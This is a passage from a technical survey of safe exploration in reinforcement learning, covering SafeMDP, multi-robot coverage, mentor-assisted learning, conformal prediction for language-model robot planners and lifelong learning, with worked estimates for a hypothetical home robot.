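To allow for such passages, Turchetta and colleagues define the comparator by what a cautious robot could find out. Let R(ε) be the region built by beginning at the safe start and repeatedly adding every state that a robot could certify as safe, reach and leave again if it knew the safety values of the region so far to within ε. R(0) is the region for a robot that knows these values exactly.

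The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never visits a state with a safety value below h, and after a finite number of readings its safe set contains all of R(ε) and nothing outside R(0). A robot running R-MAX, by contrast, had to go down the stairs to learn about them. Turchetta and colleagues believe theirs was the first proof of complete exploration in an MDP under a safety constraint.

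The number of readings is at most the smallest t for which

t / (β_t · γ_t) ≥ C · |R(0)| / ε², with β_t = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ).

Here |R(0)| is the number of states in R(0), and C depends on how noisy the readings are. B is an upper bound on how rough q is, as measured by the kernel, and γ_t is the most information that t readings can give about q.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre map of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares, with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. The rover could climb slopes of at most 30 degrees, but they set the threshold at 25 degrees for safety. They used a kernel in which heights were related over about 14.5 metres, and the height readings had a standard error of 7.5 cm. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move and stayed out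 of the crater.

The comparison algorithms show which steps matter. A version that did not check for a way back soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another ignored the safety value, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also led to an unsafe move. A version without step 4 went to the most uncertain safe place even if a reading there could not certify anything new. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

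The theorem does not cover this experiment, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of using the formula. They say they did this to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice. With δ at 5%, the formula gives an interval of at least ±20 metres for a square's height after one reading there, compared with ±11 cm in the experiment. The rover could not use an interval that wide to tell whether the next square is more than 47 cm higher.

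The formula's limit on the number of readings is just as impractical. If half of the map is safely reachable and the tolerance is 15 cm, as in the experiment, the limit is nearly 10¹⁶, even if γ never grows beyond its value for a single reading. The home robot, taking one reading a second during its working hours, would need over 600 million years to take that many.

The intervals used in the experiment give much weaker protection. With β = 2, the lower end is 1.41 standard deviations below the estimate, so even if the kernel is correct, the true value of any one state has about an 8% chance of being below the interval. The rover's safety therefore also depended on the five-degree margin and on most of its moves being well within the limit.

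### Several robots with a job to do

SafeMDP explores the whole safe region, even parts that the task doesn't require. In *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022), several robots explore only as far as their task requires. In the paper's example, three drones must position themselves so that their sensors cover as many gorilla nests as possible, while avoiding weather that would destroy them. The locations of the nests and the bad weather are unknown.

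Choosing the best positions is NP-hard even with a complete map, so the algorithm places one drone at a time, always where it adds the most coverage. Suppose there are two drones and three possible positions. The left and right positions cover four nests each, with none in common. The middle position covers five, including two of the left position's nests and two of the right's. The algorithm places the first drone in the middle, and the second adds two nests, for a total of seven. Placing the drones left and right would have covered eight. The algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

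The SafeMaC algorithm keeps two sets of places for each drone. The pessimistic set contains the places that the drone can certify as safe, and the optimistic set contains those that could still turn out to be safe. SafeMaC chooses positions from either set, using the highest nest density that the data allow. If the density around a chosen position is uncertain, the drones measure it there. If they cannot yet tell whether the position is safe, they take readings from certified places until they can. They never leave the pessimistic set. If the safe region consists of separate parts, the drones in each part do the best they can there.

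Prajapat and colleagues prove that SafeMaC reaches near-optimal coverage in finite time while keeping the drones safe, under the same assumptions about the safe start and smoothness. They tested it on synthetic problems, biodiversity monitoring and obstacle avoidance. It found better positions than algorithms that don't actively explore the safe region, and it needed fewer samples than other safe algorithms that achieve near-optimal results.

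SafeMaC extends GoOSE, an earlier algorithm for a single robot. Any ordinary exploration method can propose destinations, and GoOSE checks whether they are safe. GoOSE suits the home robot better than SafeMDP because the robot would only have to certify the states its errands require.

### When the safety model is wrong

A wrong value of c can cause an accident without warning. Suppose the floor ends just beyond cell 2, where the safety value drops from 0.9 to −0.1. The robot assumes a change of at most 0.4, so it certifies cell 3 and drives off the edge. Its earlier readings were all consistent with this assumption, because the only change larger than 0.4 was in a part of the row it had not yet visited.

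A more cautious limit slows the robot down. With c = 0.8, the robot can certify only cell 1 from the start, and a reading of 0.9 ± 0.1 there is just enough to certify cell 2. With c = 1.0, the true limit here, the robot can't certify any new cells from the same reading, so it stops safely at cell 1 but gets little done.

SafeMDP shares this weakness with safe Bayesian optimisation, the method it grew out of, which searches for a machine's best settings without trying dangerous ones. Turchetta and colleagues note that this method has already been used to tune a quadrotor's controller. Its guarantee also depends on a kernel and on a bound B on the roughness of the safety function. Data from the safe part cannot confirm B, because B covers the whole function, including parts nobody has measured.

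Turchetta and colleagues report that they had to tune the kernel's settings in the Mars experiment to achieve both safety and satisfactory exploration. They certified moves as safe directly from the Gaussian process and used c only to choose where to take readings. Their result shows that good settings exist for this terrain, but a rover on unmapped ground would need them before its first move.

One remedy is to choose a safety value whose limit c follows from geometry. Let q be the distance to the nearest drop in the floor. If the robot moves ten centimetres, q changes by at most ten centimetres, however irregular the house is. If its sensor also has a known maximum error, the robot can certify places exactly as in the row of cells, without a kernel. But without a kernel it cannot combine neighbouring readings to reduce noise, so it may explore less. It also needs a sensor that can detect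 drops.

SafeMDP also never removes a state from its safe set, which is a problem for a robot that works for years. Because its intervals cannot widen, a state classified as safe in March is still in the set in October, even if the owner has since removed the stair gate. A designer could let the intervals widen as readings age, but the proof would no longer apply, because it assumes that each state's safety value never changes.

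The assumption that the robot knows where its moves lead is nearly as demanding, because wheels slip on wet tiles. If each move along an unguarded edge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping sideways over it, a robot that makes 500 such moves has about a 39% chance of falling, even though every cell it meant to enter was safe.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) removes the need to know the dynamics exactly. The agent keeps a set of all the models of its dynamics that are still plausible. It follows only policies that stay safe for a fixed number of steps and end in a safe set under every one of these models. It collects data until its uncertainty is within a chosen tolerance at every state and action it can safely reach. The true dynamics must still be among the plausible models. If the designer's set leaves out wheel slip, the robot has the same problem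 as one with a wrong value of c.

The robot can only avoid dangers that its safety value measures. In the Mars experiment, the safety value of a move is the height of the current square minus that of the next, so only climbing can violate the threshold. Driving off a five-metre cliff therefore counts as safe if certified squares lead back up. Requiring a way back would usually prevent this, but a designer worried about falls would have to add a limit on descents, as Moldovan and Abbeel did.

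Some dangers give no gradual warning. A robot that squeezes a glass slightly harder each time may get normal readings until the glass breaks. The force changes smoothly and is easy to measure, but it is useful as a safety value only if someone already knows the breaking point. Turchetta and colleagues say that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge about the safety value, for example if that value can jump.

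### Learning to reach every state near home

*Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs* (Lim and Auer, 2012) proposed a different kind of coverage, in which the robot has no map and no reward. It must learn to reach every state that is within L expected steps of the start. Accidents are not a concern, because a reset action returns the robot to the start from any state in one step.

A place counts as "within L steps" if the robot can reach it in at most L steps on average. Suppose the robot leaves its dock through a revolving door that puts it in one of ten side rooms at random, and every side room has an exit to the garden. The robot can always reach the garden in two steps. To reach a particular side room, it has to keep resetting until the door puts it there, which takes 19 steps on average. With L = 3, the garden counts but the side rooms do not, even though the robot passes through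 one of them on every trip to the garden.

Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, explain that discovering all such states can take a number of steps exponential in L. The best route may pass through states that the robot cannot reliably reach again, so it cannot easily learn what to do there. Lim and Auer therefore count only states that the robot can reach within L expected steps by travelling through states already counted, resetting if it leaves them. Under this rule, only the dock counts in the example.

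Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm, DisCo, expands its set of mastered states one at a time.

1. Go to each mastered state and try every action there until there are enough records. Note any new states that turn up.
2. Discard a new state if no action in a mastered state leads to it with an estimated probability of at least about 1/L. The robot could not reach it in L expected steps.
3. For each remaining candidate, compute the shortest route through mastered states, using the most favourable model that fits the records.
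4. Add the candidate with the shortest route to the mastered states, if that route takes at most L expected steps. Otherwise stop, and recompute the routes to all mastered states.

DisCo also gives the owner a stronger guarantee. Lim and Auer's goal allows the robot about L steps to reach each state, so with L = 100 it could take 100 steps to reach a cupboard three steps away. DisCo finds a route to each state that is at most ε steps longer than the shortest one through states that count. After exploring, it can plan routes that penalize some steps more than others without further experience, for example if the owner wants the robot to keep off the carpet.

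Suppose 1,000 of the home robot's states count when L = 100, each action has at most two outcomes, and the owner accepts an error of one step. In the table, S is the number of states that count, A is the number of actions and Γ is the number of outcomes per action. The results for VALAE and the lower bound come from Cai, Ma and Du (2022), *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path*.

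| Bound (constants and logarithms dropped) | Source | Steps | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UcbExplore: L⁶SA/ε³ | Lim and Auer, as restated by Tarbouriech and colleagues | 10¹⁶ | 950 million |
| DisCo: L⁵ΓSA/ε² + L³S²A/ε | Tarbouriech and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 million |
| VALAE: L³SA/ε² | Cai and colleagues | 10¹⁰ | 950 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm: L³SA/ε² | Cai and colleagues | 10¹⁰ | 950 |

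These bounds grow at most logarithmically with the total number of states in the house, 102,400. If the owner accepts an error of ten steps, the formula for VALAE gives about 9.5 years, which is within a robot's working life. However, VALAE begins with a run of DisCo, and the formula leaves out the steps that run takes. The bound for that run is well above 10¹⁰ steps even at the loosest accuracy.

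As with R-MAX, learning may be much faster in practice than the bounds suggest. Tarbouriech and colleagues ran simplified versions of DisCo and UcbExplore on a small chain of states with L = 4.5. DisCo found all the qualifying states sooner at every accuracy tested, and its lead grew as the required accuracy increased.

The reset action is the main obstacle for a home robot. Cai and colleagues explain that the robot needs it because it must practise the route from the start to every goal, so it has to return to the start after each trip. Even trying each action once in each of the 1,000 states could take 10,000 trips, each ending in a reset, and no owner will carry a robot back to its dock that often.

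The robot could drive back instead, but only from places where it already has a reliable way home, and each trip would take many steps. SafeMDP can certify a way home in advance, but it needs the map that autonomous exploration is supposed to produce. A robot with neither a map nor a reset cannot rely on either guarantee.

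## Asking a mentor for help

A robot that has no map and cannot reset may still be able to ask a mentor, such as its owner, for help. A robot that asked at every step would be useless, so a guarantee has to limit both its losses and its questions. Plaut and colleagues prove such a guarantee for worlds with irreversible mistakes, infinitely many states and no resets. The robot's regret relative to its mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time. They know of no earlier proof that an agent can earn high reward in such a world while becoming self-sufficient.

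### The model

On each step, the robot observes its state and decides whether to ask the mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that state before the robot acts. The mentor follows a fixed rule π^m. The robot gets no other feedback, and the algorithm works even if the robot never observes a reward.

Regret is the difference between the reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting state and the reward the robot collects over its life. If the robot gets stuck in the cellar, its regret keeps growing.

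If the list of states were finite, asking would be almost enough by itself. The home robot could ask once in each of its 102,400 states and copy the answers from then on. It would have no regret against a mentor who always answers the same way, and its questions would take up about 1% of its decisions in the first year. One question per state is far less than the 10,000 tries of each action in each state that learning without a mentor can take, because the robot only has to know what the mentor would do.

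A real robot never sees exactly the same state twice. The pan is slightly fuller or the chair has moved, so the robot has to judge whether the mentor's earlier answer still applies.

### When an old answer still applies

Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action a in state s. For any two states s and s′,

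|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

In the current state, the robot could take the mentor's action for that state or the mentor's action for another state. The difference in safety between these two choices is at most a constant L times the distance between the states.

Suppose the robot carries a pan of hot oil, and its state is the fraction of the pan that is full. The owner walks fast if the pan is less than 0.6 full and slowly otherwise. Above 0.6, walking fast adds a 1% risk of a serious burn for every extra 0.01 of oil, so L is 1. If the robot asked at 0.58 and uses the answer "fast" at 0.62, it adds a 2% risk, which is within the limit of 4%.

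The assumption fails if the risk jumps at some threshold. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example in which a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1 mm spot is not. They reply that a better description of the two cases would place them far apart, and that the agent needs neither this description nor the value of L, only the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant one it has asked about. This still requires a correct measure of distance.

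### When the robot asks

The algorithm combines an ordinary learning algorithm, called the default learner, with a test for unfamiliar states. On each of T steps, it does the following.

1. Let the default learner propose an action, such as "fast".
2. Search the recorded answers for a state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is one, take the proposed action. Otherwise, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and record the state and the answer.
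4. Whatever happened in step 3, ask with probability k/T and use the answer to train the default learner.

The robot cannot walk fast on the basis of a nearby state where the mentor chose "slow". For a state space with n dimensions, ε is T^(−1/(n+1)) and k is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In the pan example, n is 1. Over a year of 10.5 million steps (T), ε is about 0.0003 and the robot asks a training question on about one step in 57.

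### From a harmless world to a dangerous one

The proof has three stages, called reductions, each of which turns an algorithm that works in an easier setting into one that works in a harder setting.

Learning is easiest when nothing terrible can happen and the learner finds out the right answer after every step. In this setting, standard algorithms make few mistakes if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple rules. In the first reduction, the learner sees the answer only on the random training steps. These are a fair sample of all steps, so each mistake on a training step corresponds to about 57 mistakes in total.

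The second reduction makes catastrophes possible. If the robot acts without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one, so a mistake adds at most L · ε to the risk. With L and the other constants set to 1, the robot makes 57 mistakes in the year, each adding at most 0.03%, for a total added risk of at most 1.8%.

The total added risk shrinks if the designer plans for a longer life, because the algorithm then uses a smaller ε. A robot set up for ten years has an added risk of about 1% over the decade, but it asks about a million questions, compared with 185,000 for a robot set up for one year.

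A robot can avoid catastrophe by staying on its dock, without earning any reward. The third reduction relies on the robot never observing μ. The robot behaves the same way whatever the dangers are, so the safety guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore count an action as a "catastrophe" if it sends the robot towards different states from those the mentor's action would lead to, assuming that the probabilities of the next states also satisfy local generalization.

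At any time, the probability that the robot is in any given set of states then differs from the mentor's by at most about 1.8 percentage points. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states lowers the expected reward by at most about 0.018 per step, or 185,000 over the year. The algorithm does not change.

### Mentors whose rules cannot be learned

The proof works only if the mentor's rule is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had already shown in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without this condition, if the number of questions grows more slowly than time, the probability of a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of states in advance.

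The states in their example are the numbers from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The risk therefore never jumps at a border, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next.

Suppose there are 100,000 sections, L is 1, and the robot asks 10,000 questions in its first year. It asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, where it can only guess and is wrong about half the time. On average, a wrong guess has only about a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the robot makes about 4.7 million wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe is less than 1 in 100,000.

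The sections cannot be too narrow, because narrower sections make each wrong guess less dangerous. With as many sections as steps, even a robot that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of about 61%. The example works if the number of sections is between the number of questions and the number of steps.

A household does not usually have 100,000 unrelated safety rules, but the result shows that a perfectly safe owner and gradual dangers are not enough. The owner's behaviour must also follow a pattern that the robot can learn from a limited number of answers. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that these conditions together are sufficient for avoiding catastrophe, but left open whether the agent could also earn high reward.

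### The home robot's questions

For an n-dimensional state space, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The bounds on the average loss per step and the fraction of steps with a question are therefore of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table sets all constants to 1 and drops logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Average loss per step after a year | Questions per day in that year | Working time until the average loss is 0.1 |
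|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 500 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3,800 | 9.5 years |
| 10 | 0.48 | 13,800 | 1 quadrillion years |

With ten dimensions, the robot asks for help about every other second and may still lose almost half the available reward. The seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, without counting anything in the room. The mentor's answers have to cover the whole space, and the number of small regions to cover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier guarantee by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite worlds where the agent can recover from every error, has the same exponent. Traps therefore don't seem to cause the slow learning here.

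A factor of d log T + 1/σ weakens the regret bound further, where d measures the complexity of the class of rules and σ describes how unpredictable the next state is. If an opponent could choose the oil levels, it could always pick one between the highest level known to be "fast" and the lowest known to be "slow", and the learner might be wrong every time. To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume either that it cannot happen with the given class of rules, or that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution.

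Even with d and σ both equal to 1, the factor is about 17. The first row of the table then becomes 0.30, and with three dimensions the bound gives no guarantee until more than 30,000 years have passed. The next position of a robot that moves at most 30 centimetres per second in a flat of 100 square metres is very predictable, so 1/σ is about 350 or more.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting from recorded examples, so that the mentor's live answers would not have to cover everything.

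### Doing better than the mentor

Suppose the owner never goes near the cellar stairs but always takes the slow corridor to the bedroom. A robot that copies this has no regret against the owner, and it loses 200 seconds a day for life. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, measures regret against the optimal policy instead. The agent can hand over a step to an advisor, who must meet two conditions in every state:

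- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long term with a probability greater than some ε.

An owner who picks a corridor at random meets both conditions, but one who never uses the fast corridor fails the second. Asking the random owner on every trip would not help, because the robot would lose an average of five seconds per trip forever.

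Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the house and the advisor's habits. It works in intervals, and at the start of each one it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the advisor acts. The agent updates its probabilities after every step and removes hypotheses that have become unlikely.

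The robot can therefore learn from the random owner that both corridors are safe and the stairs are not, and work out for itself that the left corridor is quicker. The number of questions it asks grows only as (1−γ)^(−1/4), where γ is the discount factor, so a robot that looks 10,000 times as far ahead asks ten times as many questions.

The regret bound, as a fraction of the largest possible reward, is a constant times

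(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, and t is roughly how much reward a recoverable error can lose. For a horizon of one year, ten actions, an advisor who acts optimally at least 10% of the time, a t of 1,000, and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.54 with two hypotheses and more than 300 with a hundred, although the loss can never exceed 1. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts about a house are enough to produce 1,024 hypotheses.

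Cohen and colleagues drop the finite list. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable world and a range of policies that the mentor might have. It estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for the next few steps, and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward, so it can outperform its mentor.

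In the long run, Mentee's expected future reward is at least what the mentor could get from the same situation. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. A wrecked agent still satisfies this guarantee, as it does asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself through a wrong prediction while pursuing reward.

They tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave −30 reward on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. At that rate, the home robot would ask for help about 1,900 times a day.

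| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Mentee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The mentor, living their own life | The optimal policy, living its own life | The mentor, starting from the agent's current situation |
| What the mentor must do | Follow a fixed rule from a known, learnable class | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Follow a policy that the agent considers possible |
| World | Infinitely many states, with similar risks in similar states | Finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses | Any computable world |
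| Speed of learning | Slow in high dimensions | Slow with many hypotheses | None stated |

### Asking for help on real robots

Robots have already used a more modest guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a large language model, a program trained to predict text. If someone tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the model may confidently choose the metal one.

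KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for "none of these", and reads the probability that the model gives to each. It keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any model's confidence scores, however unreliable. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example scenarios and label the right answer in each. In the simplest version, with a target of 85%, they sort the 400 probabilities that the model gave to the right answers from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the 341st. The right answer in a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in this ranking, so it meets the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or just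 over 85%.

That figure is an average over all the example sets they might have collected. To be 99% sure that the target holds for the set they have, they aim higher, at about 89% in this case. For tasks with several steps, each task's score is the lowest probability that any of its right answers received, so the guarantee covers the whole task. An 85% guarantee for each step could leave a five-step task with a success rate of only 44%.

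Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and on a mobile robot that tidied an office kitchen.

| | Toy food, several steps | Office kitchen, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Plan correct | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |
| Task completed by a robot that never asks | 38% | 51% |

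The plans met their targets, but the robot completed fewer tasks in the kitchen because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. A weaker language model, GPT-3.5, also met the 85% target for plans, but it had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

An owner might find 85% low, since a home robot that runs twenty errands a day may get three of them wrong. Some of these failures are harmless, because the person sees that no option is right and stops the robot. In the others, the robot is left with a single wrong option and carries it out. The guarantee doesn't make a serious mistake, such as the one with the metal bowl, any less likely than a minor one, such as misplacing an apple. A target of 99.9% would need at least 999 labelled scenarios, since with fewer the robot would have to ask for help every time.

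The guarantee also requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose the owner labels 400 scenarios in March and a lodger with different habits moves in during June. If the model now scores half of the right answers below the threshold, the true rate falls to 50%. The robot may not ask any more often than before, because it treats a single confident answer as certain even when that answer is wrong. Learning also changes the robot's confidence scores, so the old threshold no longer fits even if the household stays the same. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman (2026) writes that such guarantees in motion planning "collapse" when the distribution shifts. The paper proposes observing a quantity that drives the change, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic data to match it, which requires knowing in advance which quantity matters.

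Other successors to KnowNo address different parts of the problem. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that the robot asks for help less often, but still computes the threshold beforehand. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate network to predict when a robot needs help, and compares it with conformal methods on familiar data and with moved or unseen objects. The conformal guarantee formally holds only for the familiar data. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that follow directions given in words.

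### Mistaken, slow and short-sighted mentors

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. If each of the owner's actions carried a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster, the owner would have about a 65% chance of causing one in the home robot's 10.5 million yearly decisions. A robot that adds only 1.8% to that is not safe. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

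Occasional mistakes by the mentor also weaken these guarantees. The later proof by Plaut and colleagues assumes that some rule in the known class matches every answer the mentor gives. Without this assumption, the usual bounds for the default learner are too weak to give sublinear regret. A tired owner who answers "fast" once at 0.9 breaks the assumption, and the robot records the mistake and may reuse it at similar levels. Kosoy's agent treats anything the advisor might do as safe, so one such mistake could lead it to treat a fatal action as safe. Ren and colleagues likewise assume faithful answers and leave human error to future work.

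Speed is also a problem, because the models assume that the mentor answers before the robot acts. At ten seconds per answer, the 500 daily questions of the one-dimensional case would take about an hour and a half, and the 3,800 of the three-dimensional case would take longer than the working day. The robot must also be able to wait for the answer, which it can do in front of a cupboard but not while it is tipping over.

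A machine mentor could answer faster than a human. Cohen and colleagues propose using an existing agent that people trust to be safe but that may perform poorly. This suits Kosoy's agent and Mentee because both can outperform their mentors, although Kosoy's advisor must still sometimes act optimally. Plaut and colleagues judge their robot against its mentor, so a timid mentor sets a low standard.

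The owner may also fail to foresee harm. Instead of asking for help, a robot could act while a person watches and vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the person can recognise every danger in time, but doubt that anyone can in complex environments. Someone who has never mixed bleach with descaler may have avoided it by habit, without knowing that the mixture gives off poisonous gas. A robot can safely copy such an owner, but the owner would not veto the mixture if the robot reached for both bottles. Copying protects the robot only while it does what the owner does, and a robot that improves on its mentor has to depart from some of the mentor's habits.

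The robot must notice when it is in an unfamiliar state. Plaut and colleagues assume that it observes its state completely and measures distances between states perfectly, and they call reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs a major open problem. If the camera shows a wet floor as dry, the state looks familiar and the robot does not ask for help.

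## Regret over a sequence of tasks

A robot that moves from one task to the next must judge whether everything it has learned still applies, just as a robot that asks a mentor for help must judge whether an old answer applies to a new state. If it starts from scratch on each task, it has to repeat all of its exploration. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly notes that, for an agent that only makes predictions, using a fresh learner for each episode multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of episodes. But if the robot treats a new task as a familiar one, it may do worse than if it had started from scratch. Researchers call this negative transfer.

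Guarantees for lifelong learning apply to the total loss over the sequence of tasks, so exploration that would not be worthwhile for one task can reduce the total loss over a hundred.

### When to look for a new kind of task

*The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2015) considers an agent that faces T tasks in a row and spends H steps on each. Every task is one of C MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities or rewards. The agent doesn't know these MDPs, how many there are, or which one it is facing. An opponent may choose the order of the tasks to mislead it.

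Suppose the home robot works in a holiday flat where a new guest, one of five kinds, arrives every morning. The robot can explore the new guest's preferences fully, or assume that it already knows this kind of guest. Brunskill and Li model this choice as a version of the classic coupon-collector problem, which asks how long it takes to collect one coupon of every type. In each round, the robot either probes the coupon, which reveals its type, or skips it. The table gives invented figures for the number of steps lost in the flat, out of 28,800 in a day.

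| | Known kind of guest | New kind of guest |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 500 | 28,800 |
| Probe | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the robot skips probing, it incurs a little regret when the task is of a known kind, because it still has to work out which one, but it can waste the whole day when the kind is new. The robot learns how much regret a choice caused only if it probes.

The comparator is an ideal robot that can tell in advance whether a guest is of a new kind, so it probes exactly once per kind. Brunskill and Li analyse two strategies for a robot without this ability.

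- Explore-first probes every task for a while and then never again. To choose when to stop, it needs to know how rare the rarest kind is.
- ForcedExp probes task t with probability 1/√t, so it always probes the first task and probes the hundredth with a probability of 10%. It needs no knowledge of the kinds.

ForcedExp's expected regret is at most (C·ρ₃ + 2ρ₁)·√T, where ρ₃ is the loss from skipping a new kind of task and ρ₁ is the loss from probing a known one. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate in every case. For example, suppose one kind makes up 1% of 10,000 tasks. The robot must probe about a hundred tasks (√10,000) to have a good chance of finding that kind, and most of these probes are wasted. If it never finds it, it mishandles about the same number of tasks.

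### One hundred tasks of five kinds

If each guest is equally likely to be of any kind, the strategies have the following expected losses over 100 guests.

| Strategy | Steps lost |
|---|---|
| Explore every guest from scratch | 1,000,000 |
| ForcedExp | 490,000 |
| Explore-first, knowing that each kind makes up a fifth of guests | 290,000 |
| Ideal robot, which explores once per kind | 97,500 |

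ForcedExp probes about 19 guests and mishandles about nine whose kind it has not yet discovered. It loses half as much as a robot that always starts from scratch, but five times as much as the ideal robot. The theorem only guarantees that the loss is at most 1.7 million steps, and it guarantees an improvement over starting from scratch only after about 300 guests.

ForcedExp chooses whether to probe before it has any data from the task. It could instead start probing when a guest fits no known kind. Brunskill and Li say this may help in practice but does not improve the worst case. For example, a new kind of guest may accept tea just as a known kind does but much prefer coffee, which the robot never offers because no known kind likes it.

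They tested this difficulty in a simulated 5 × 5 grid, where the fourth kind of task looked like the third but had a better reward in the opposite corner. This kind appeared only after explore-first had stopped probing, so explore-first found the better reward only if it happened to reach that corner. ForcedExp kept probing and eventually earned more.

The second simulation used four models of how people work with a robot to paint a box, which other researchers had built from human data. It had 605 states and 27 actions, and one kind of person appeared 7% of the time. Over 80 tasks, ForcedExp earned 1.4% more reward than explore-first. It was 2.4% ahead while explore-first was still probing and about 2% behind afterwards. No people took part in the simulation, and the comparison does not show how much either method gains over starting from scratch.

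### What the lifelong guarantee requires

In the full algorithm, probing means trying every action in every state many times. Skipping means running a relative of R-MAX that only has to find out which of the known MDPs it is in. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε below optimal is of order

T · C·D/Γ² + C · H · √T,

ignoring logarithms. D is the diameter, and Γ is the least amount by which any two kinds differ in at least one state-action pair. With five kinds, a diameter of 1,000 and a Γ of 0.1, the first term is 500,000 steps per task, or about 17 working days. It does not depend on the number of states, unlike the single-task PAC bounds, which ran to at least 10 billion steps for the home robot.

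However, each task must last long enough for the robot to explore it fully. Brunskill and Li require on the order of S·A·N·max(1/Γ², D²) steps, where N is the number of possible outcomes per action. For the home robot with two outcomes per action, that is 2 trillion steps, or nearly 200,000 working years per guest. The guarantee also assumes a finite diameter, which rules out traps. Brunskill and Li explain that without these two assumptions, an agent could get stuck in states where it cannot tell which kind of task it has.

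A robot could also use earlier tasks to learn how to explore. *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Garcia and Thomas, 2019) trains an advisor that chooses the action whenever the agent explores. The agent's whole lifetime on one task is a single episode for the advisor. The paper shows that finding the best advisor is itself an MDP, but it gives no regret bound. Training may also require many tasks.

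### Many errands in one house

A household robot's errands change, but the doors and floors behave the same way. *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Yang and Cheng, 2022) assumes that tasks differ only in their rewards and that the agent learns at the start what the task is. What the robot learns about a door while fetching a cup then also helps it take out the rubbish, because it can reuse all its recorded transitions and apply the new task's rewards to them.

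A basic version of the algorithm does this but has to replan from all its data for every new task. The main algorithm, UCBlvd, plans for a few representative tasks and combines the results into one value function that covers all tasks. It replans only when it has gathered enough new information about the house.

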